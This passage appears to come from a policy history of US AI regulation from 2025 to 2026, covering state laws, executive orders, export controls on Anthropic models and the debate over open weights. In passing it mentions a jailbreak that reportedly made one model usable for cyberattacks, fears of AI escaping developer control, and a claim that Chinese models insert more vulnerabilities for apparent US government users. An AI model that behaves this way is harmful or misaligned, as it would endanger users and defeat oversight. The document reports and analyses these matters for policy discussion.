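The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, promoted open weights, whereas the NTIA had only advised a year earlier against restricting them for the time being. The administration argued that startups can adapt open models, hospitals and banks can use them without sending out sensitive data, and researchers need them for experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in having the world build on American models. It let each developer decide whether to publish, and offered help with access to computing power. Semafor's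 *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried about China benefiting from what America shared.

Startups' choices gave the China argument some support. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reported that most startups using open models had chosen Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In August OpenAI published the weights of two models, its first open language models since 2019.

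The plan contained more for safety advocates than Vance's speech had led them to expect. The administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it called for research into interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and control. It also wanted to require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce that requirement. Jeremy Howard had suggested something similar in 2023 as an alternative to restricting models.

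The government also kept its office for testing AI models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and told it to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Under the plan, CAISI would do this in partnership with developers, but it had no power to stop a release.

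### The ten-year ban

With Biden's order gone and no federal law in place, state legislatures became the main source of AI rules. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions concern spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. His first version tied it to $500 million in new funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said later wording put $42 billion at risk.

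Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the ban, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would overwhelm small companies. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more on the way.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the moratorium's opponents. They wanted to keep state laws against deepfakes and robocalls, or to protect children, and they objected to choosing between those laws and broadband funding. Few of them were thinking about the risk of human extinction.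 Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states' AI rules were valuable.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain laws, Inside Privacy reported, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, voted to keep it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost, but too few Republicans supported even the negotiated version for it to pass.

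### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

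New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027. New York also created an office within its financial regulator to oversee the developers.

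| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of size | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Bar on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
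| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it. The largest fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it would not deter a company that had decided to conceal something important, though the bad publicity might. Neither law restricts open weights. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would fall far below the compute threshold, so accelerationists can fairly complain that the rules bind leading American developers but miss an efficient Chinese rival.

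Anthropic supported SB 53. In October, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

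Sacks's charge does not fit SB 53 well, because the law puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million of revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but almost no startups. He would have a stronger case against a future version with a lower threshold, or against the many state bills that regulate ordinary AI products.

### The order against state laws

Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. He argued that 50 different sets of rules are hard on startups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders into interstate commerce. As an example of bias, he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might make models give false answers.

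A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one works through pressure:

1. The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department lists the "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list lose access to part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, and other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
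3. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs".
4. Sacks and Kratsios draft a bill for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws. It must leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI.

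Sacks's office appears in six of the order's nine sections, and the Revolving Door Project credits him with writing the order. The exemption for child safety addressed one of the objections that had defeated the ten-year ban, but Trump did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. The July plan had promised not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", but under the order federal officials would decide which state laws were too onerous.

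### Preemption and the distrust of central control

Beff Jezos wanted many separate governments whose competition would show which rules work, and Andreessen had quoted Hayek against central planners. Fifty states with different AI laws roughly match that experiment. To ban state AI laws for ten years, Congress would have to assume it already knows that no state will find a worthwhile rule in that time.

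A good reply is that preemption prevents one large state from acting as the central planner for the whole country. An AI company sells the same model everywhere because training a separate one for each state would be expensive. California's rules therefore tend to become the whole country's, though Texans can't vote for California's legislators. Preemption also reduces the total amount of government power, provided that the federal government doesn't replace the state laws with its own.

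That reply works best against rules on how developers build models, but poorly against a state law on, say, deepfakes of local candidates. Besides removing power, the order gave federal officials new ways to reward and punish states, and it started work on a federal reporting standard. Officials with other aims can use both later.

Accelerationists who consistently feared concentrated power should therefore have hesitated over the order, even if they disliked every law on the list. Supporters of preemption in Washington mainly wanted fewer rules and accepted central power as a way to get them. Safety advocates were inconsistent too, since many had long wanted one strong national regulator but now defended the right of states to differ.

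### The case for regulating uses

The week after the order, a16z published nine proposals for Congress as *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, The Daily Upside reported. The roadmap would have Congress set the rules for developing models and leave states to punish harmful uses, such as fraud or discrimination in hiring. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, had argued for this division in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He set out the full case in January 2026 with his colleagues Martin Casado and Jai Ramaswamy on the podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*.

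Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, thought the law should treat AI models as it treats malware, by punishing harmful use. In the United States, using malware to break into someone's computer is a crime, but writing it is not in itself a crime, because security testers need the same code that criminals do. Existing laws against fraud or unfair lending already apply to people who use AI. Where there are gaps, he wanted new laws that do not mention a particular technology, so that they would not go out of date.

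Casado added that a law on development must describe the system it covers, and that no definition of AI has lasted. He wanted evidence of marginal risk before regulating, and cited Dawn Song, who is more worried about AI than he is and considers marginal risk an open research question. Without an answer, he argued, legislators cannot know whether a rule addresses the danger or makes it worse. When Perault asked whether waiting to regulate had failed with social media, Ramaswamy replied that in 1998 nobody could have known what to regulate.

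Casado also said that doubts about future rules had just led an investor to withdraw an offer to a startup, and that losing the offer would probably kill the company. He estimated that 80% of the startups that pitched to him and used an open model used a Chinese one. He thought fear of regulation and copyright lawsuits was keeping American companies from publishing strong models.

Casado's evidence for the effect on open models is weak. By January 2026, Biden's order had been revoked for a year, SB 1047 had never become law, and SB 53 did not restrict weights. Chinese developers published their models even though they had to register public chatbots with their own government. Casado himself gave a simpler explanation, that the company in second place often gives its product away to win users while the leader charges for its own.

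### Harms that come before any use

Safety advocates reply that a law on how models are used comes too late for some of the worst dangers. Anderljung and colleagues named two in 2023. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can run a new model internally before any customer sees it. A third danger is that a system escapes its developer's control during training or testing, when no user has committed a crime and the developer may have intended nothing illegal.

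The malware comparison suggests where the line might fall between regulating after harm and regulating before it. Malware can do a lot of damage, but victims can usually restore their systems. For dangerous pathogens, American law requires laboratories to register before they may keep certain viruses and toxins, even for good purposes.

The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in the 1980s why punishment afterwards sometimes fails to make people careful. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 1% risk each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year to remove the risk, even though that would prevent fifty times as much expected harm. Shavell's analysis also supports a16z on ordinary harms, because liability tends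 to work better than rules made in advance when companies can pay for the damage and know their own risks better than officials do.

Casado accepted an exception. If someone showed that a method of development produced a system nobody could contain, he would say "don't do that", but he thought nobody had shown this. Somebody has to look for the evidence, though, and the companies best placed to find it have a reason not to. The roadmap partly addresses this problem by suggesting a federal office to test models for abilities such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. It does not say whether developers would have to cooperate or what would happen after a bad result.

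a16z accepted a short national transparency label giving a model's maker, release date, intended uses, languages and terms. SB 53 requires nearly the same list from every developer it covers, but also requires risk assessments from large developers, which a16z left out. The roadmap also argues that AI adds no net risk of cyberattacks because it helps defenders as well as attackers. This argument is weak because AI could help attackers more than defenders. And if marginal risk is still an open question, as Casado said, a16z cannot know that it is zero.

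### Campaign money

Accelerationists also tried to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

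Leading the Future's early targets included Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which The Cognitive Revolution discusses with Perault in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, thought targeting Bores was a mistake. Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had spent heavily to defeat a few critics and frightened the rest of Congress. But Bores used the attacks to gain publicity and raise money. Leicht admitted that Bores might still lose, but thought the strategy had already been weakened, because the threat of such spending works only if everyone agrees that it caused the targeted candidate's defeat.

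About 15 months after Trump's inauguration, he argued more broadly that accelerationists were losing ground by opposing everything. They had reached a stalemate in Washington, with no ban on state laws and no substantial regulation either. But delay affected only whether a law passed, not what it said, and people who denied that a law was needed couldn't help write it. After a serious accident, frightened politicians would adopt whatever proposals were ready, and those would come from the accelerationists' opponents. Meanwhile, careless companies would keep causing visible harm, and moderates in the 2028 primaries would have no record to defend against populists of the left and right.

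Leicht wanted accelerationists to support a real law in 2027, with some outside oversight of developers and help for workers, and to fund moderates who would vote for it. He saw a hint of this approach in a new OpenAI policy paper, though he suspected the paper might be only public relations.

He underrated what the delay achieved. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act were much weaker than SB 1047, and companies could build as they liked in each year without federal rules. But he was right that the support was shallow. Much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

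## February to July 2026: the US government starts to control releases

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing limits on AI developers and trying to stop the states from adding new ones. Between February and July 2026, it blacklisted one American developer, made the same company withdraw two models, and delayed a competitor's launch. Congress passed no law on frontier AI during those months, so officials relied on existing powers and on requests that companies could not easily refuse.

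### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first clash was about how the military could use AI. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. Until early 2026, its Claude models were the only AI that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Transport Topics reported that talks over new terms broke down after Anthropic demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

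In a Truth Social post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from doing any business with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth complained of the "ideological whims of Big Tech" and gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another provider. The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither man cited a legal authority.

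In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon cited as its authority a military procurement statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress wrote both laws to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon had never applied the "supply chain risk" label to an American company, according to Quartz (2026). The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

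Even the narrower version fits the law badly. Federal rules define a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Just Security noted that both sides agreed the talks had failed over terms of use, and Hegseth meant to keep the software in service for up to six months despite the alleged risk. If the government disliked Anthropic's terms, it could buy from another supplier. The designation also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

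### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After that, it was no longer safe to assume that AI gave attackers as little extra help as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had found in early 2024.

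Much now depended on who got such a model first. Suppose it finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's maintainers can repair 50 a week. Repairing them all would take 20 weeks, so a month's head start would let the maintainers fix a little over 200 before attackers could search for the rest with the same model. Early access for defenders therefore became the main idea in the US government's response.

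Marc Andreessen asked in 2023 how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. With Mythos Preview, engineers now had an answer for cyberattacks that they could check one flaw at a time. The model did not settle whether a future system might escape human control, the possibility that many safety advocates fear most.

### The order of 2 June

Officials argued for months over whether the cyber danger justified slowing developers down, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump put off signing a first draft in May because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other outsiders saw it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*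 (2026).

David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, had pushed for a voluntary system. He argued that compulsory licensing would amount to regulatory capture by the largest laboratories, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, follows his design:

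1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

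Trump thus replaced Biden's compute threshold with a secret capability threshold. He relied on his general powers as president and invoked no particular statute. A later analysis in Just Security explained that he could not lawfully have made the system compulsory without a statute, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a significant loss for the administration's accelerationist wing. The commentator thought the order laid the groundwork for licensing, and called it "egregious" to classify the details when most laboratory staff lack security clearances. On the other side, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) said the order had the right structure but should have been compulsory.

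### Amodei's case for going beyond transparency

On 10 June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay asking Congress for a power that Trump had just disclaimed. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. He said Anthropic had made the same mistake with its own voluntary safety policy, in which requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work. He cited Hayek and Collingridge, whose arguments accelerationists and their critics had been using since 2023.

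Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. It expected published tests and incident reports to reveal the dangers, so that legislators could then write precise rules. Amodei thought Mythos Preview had made the cyber danger plain, and that biological danger might follow soon. He thought transparency laws were no longer enough, because a developer could disclose a risk and still release the model. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

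The accompanying proposal by Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, so it too would miss an efficient model such as Kimi K2. Anthropic conceded that dangerous models may later need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

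Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. At least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would examine its models and publish a review of its risk report.

A government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
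- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also proposed ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to sue and persuade a court, though it could take temporary measures in an emergency. It could not act on its own opinion of the danger, and it would have to treat models with equivalent abilities alike.

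The proposal is weaker in one respect than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because the agency would often act after a release. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before passengers fly, whereas Anthropic's fourth ground concerns the risk of models "as deployed". The proposal still goes further than the plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

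### The burden on open developers

Critics thought these duties would most burden companies that publish their weights. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argued that a rich closed laboratory can afford a compliance team and outside evaluators, but most publishers of open models cannot. Amodei's essay does not address the effect on these publishers.

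Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4%. A company that spends $1 billion on research and gives its models away would have no sales of those models to cover the cost. This uneven burden is real but limited, because a startup below the spending and revenue thresholds would pay nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* reviewed the charge of regulatory capture and described an exemption for smaller developers as "the right structure".

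The duty to secure model weights is a harder problem for a large developer that releases its weights, and the thresholds do not solve it. Anthropic wants companies to protect weights from theft, which a company could do until it published them. The proposal does not forbid publication, but an evaluator must judge the risk that remains after safeguards, so a model that passes behind a company's filters could fail if its weights are released. Amodei discussed open weights separately in a July statement.

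### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model with Mythos-class abilities meant for general use. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it that it would need a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice.

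According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, an export regulation, lets it require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

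Using the same tool on a chatbot raised two legal problems. First, the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software on an American server was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it. Second, the regulation about military intelligence applies only to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, whatever their nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all remote use.

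The two sides also disagreed about what had happened. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) that made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick in which the model was asked to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It says this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

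Anthropic's argument was about marginal risk, and a trial of the jailbroken Fable against GPT-5.5 on the same software could have tested it. Neither side published such a comparison, so outsiders could not tell how much danger the withdrawal had removed. Before the launch, the US government, British officials and private groups had helped to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to stop a release.

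Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5. It also reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks proactively, according to DW. Fable 5 returned the next day. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

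### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company did not want this to "become the long-term default". On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared a wide release. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, but Sam Altman described a negotiation in which the company hoped to do better "next time".

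Officials' treatment of OpenAI weakens the theory that they were only pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from it that Anthropic had not been a special case.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Each decision rested on a different power, and the public could read the full terms of only one.

| Decision | Who made it | Legal power | What officials published |
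|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic, 27 February | Trump and Hegseth | Two procurement laws, which the Pentagon cited four days later | Posts on social media |
| Early-access order, 2 June | Trump | General presidential authority | The order, but not the benchmark |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lutnick | Export control law | No text of the letter, though reporters saw copies |
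| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None stated | No standard for the request |

In early August, officials finished the framework that the June order required, but they kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, called it a de facto licensing system and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, but evidence for his description also comes from Sacks. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic declined a request to withdraw a model and the government then forced it to, which gave developers good reason to treat the next request as an order.

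Accelerationists had long predicted this kind of power. Before the export controls, the free-market James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". Lutnick published no test that Fable had failed, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and Hegseth celebrated the letter as vindication of his own quarrel with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who gives one party's national committee early access to the best model before an election and secretly denies it to the other. Nobody has shown that officials did anything like this, though the secrecy would make it hard to find out.

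The restrictions also worked against the spread of American AI abroad, a cause that accelerationists care about. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the cutoff had made foreign governments more eager to stop depending on American AI. War on the Rocks added that every unpredictable pause gives customers a reason to move to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

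But Congress had passed no law on frontier AI throughout this period, which is what accelerationists usually recommend. Officials instead used statutes written for foreign suppliers and chip exports. Trump's promise of a voluntary system did not prevent this either, because the disclaimer in his order covers only what that section authorises, and the export control law gave Lutnick a separate power.

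Safety advocates could therefore argue that clear early rules would have protected developers as well as the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Biden's rescinded order had required companies to share safety test results, including those on jailbreaks. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have made export controls unnecessary. By June some people in the industry missed Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

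However, rules require people who can apply them, and the federal testing centre, CAISI, had a budget of $15 million when the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year. A new safety law would also leave the government's existing powers in place unless Congress limited them. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration which legal authorities it planned to use and what standards it applied (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, whatever power the government used.

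The episode supports the accelerationists' fear of arbitrary power. It also supports the safety advocates' remedy, provided that the rules bind officials as well as companies. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's plan, Commerce would have needed an evaluator's finding and a court's agreement before acting, or at least would have had to use a temporary order that expired unless a judge upheld it. Either process would have been slower than sending a letter, and the delay would matter if Sacks was right about the weapon.

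Accelerationists can cite the letter as evidence that governments can safely wait to make rules, since Lutnick had Fable 5 removed after only three days on the market. But the removal worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

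## July to November 2026: open weights and mandatory testing

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. It published all 2.8 trillion parameters that day, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. After that, the Commerce Department could not have taken K3 out of circulation with a letter, as it had done with Fable 5.

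Few people own hardware that can run K3, though an attacker could rent it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of a home computer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that K3 needs specialised data-centre chips, almost all of them made by American companies.

### Reports of a ban

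On 20 July, Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the Trump administration might ban the strongest Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American users without a licence. They had also considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for any breach. Colleagues who wanted to protect innovation had blocked these plans, but some of them had since left. Officials could also use procurement rules and public pressure to make companies drop Chinese models without a formal ban.

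David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every few months. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was meanwhile considering its own limits on exports of Chinese models.

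McGuire argued for a ban on Chinese models, not on open weights in general. AI now writes much of the world's code, and he cited evidence that Chinese models insert more vulnerabilities when their users appear to be US government employees. A company might try to train this behaviour away, but could not confirm from the weights that it had succeeded. McGuire would therefore forbid American businesses to deal in Chinese models and American cloud companies to host them, but would not punish individuals for downloading them. Such a ban might keep sabotaged code out of American products, but it would not stop criminals overseas from using K3 to attack them.

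### The letter of 24 July

Companies that opposed restrictions made their case in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it in the first post on his personal X account (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot. They argued that open AI models could become a foundation for American industry, much as open-source software already runs most of the internet and many military systems.

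Their economic argument starts with cost. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training one themselves or paying the highest prices for every task. The savings can be large. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, priced one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

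The signatories also expect open models to create competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They argue that a customer with its own copy of a model keeps its data, can adapt the model, and does not depend on one supplier. This argument had a recent example in June, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

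On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since it can still be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders never see. If an economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer has published weights, it can't control them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories do not think this justifies a ban. They want safety measures "tied to real and demonstrated harms", along with public investment in computing power, datasets and testing tools. The demand for demonstrated harm is hard to reconcile with their admission, because the weights can't be withdrawn once the harm has been demonstrated.

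### Who signed

Nvidia's copy of the letter lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, IBM, Palantir and Mistral. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic are not among them, though some accounts wrongly name Google and OpenAI as part of the original 25. OpenAI had joined an expanded list on Microsoft's website by 28 July, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). The list had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), eventually included Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

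Google and OpenAI could sign without changing their business, since the letter opposes restrictions but does not commit anyone to publishing a model. Forlini doubted that many signatories were acting on principle. Nvidia sells chips, and Replit, a coding company that trains no models of its own, benefits when models are cheaper. OpenAI had just had to negotiate the launch of GPT-5.6 with the government and may have wanted to discourage further intervention.

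### The dispute over distillation

American laboratories distil their own models to make smaller versions, but their terms of service forbid rivals to train on the models' outputs. The White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on data illicitly taken from American laboratories, using banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire noted that K3 often introduces itself as Anthropic's Claude. That fits the accusation but does not prove it, because K3 could have learned to do this from Claude's writing on the internet, where it is widespread.

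The signatories warn policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation. They call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, a remedy Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted. The agreement is narrower than it seems, because the letter doesn't settle whether a customer who breaks a laboratory's terms of service has acted unlawfully. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later disagreed with Amodei and defended the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

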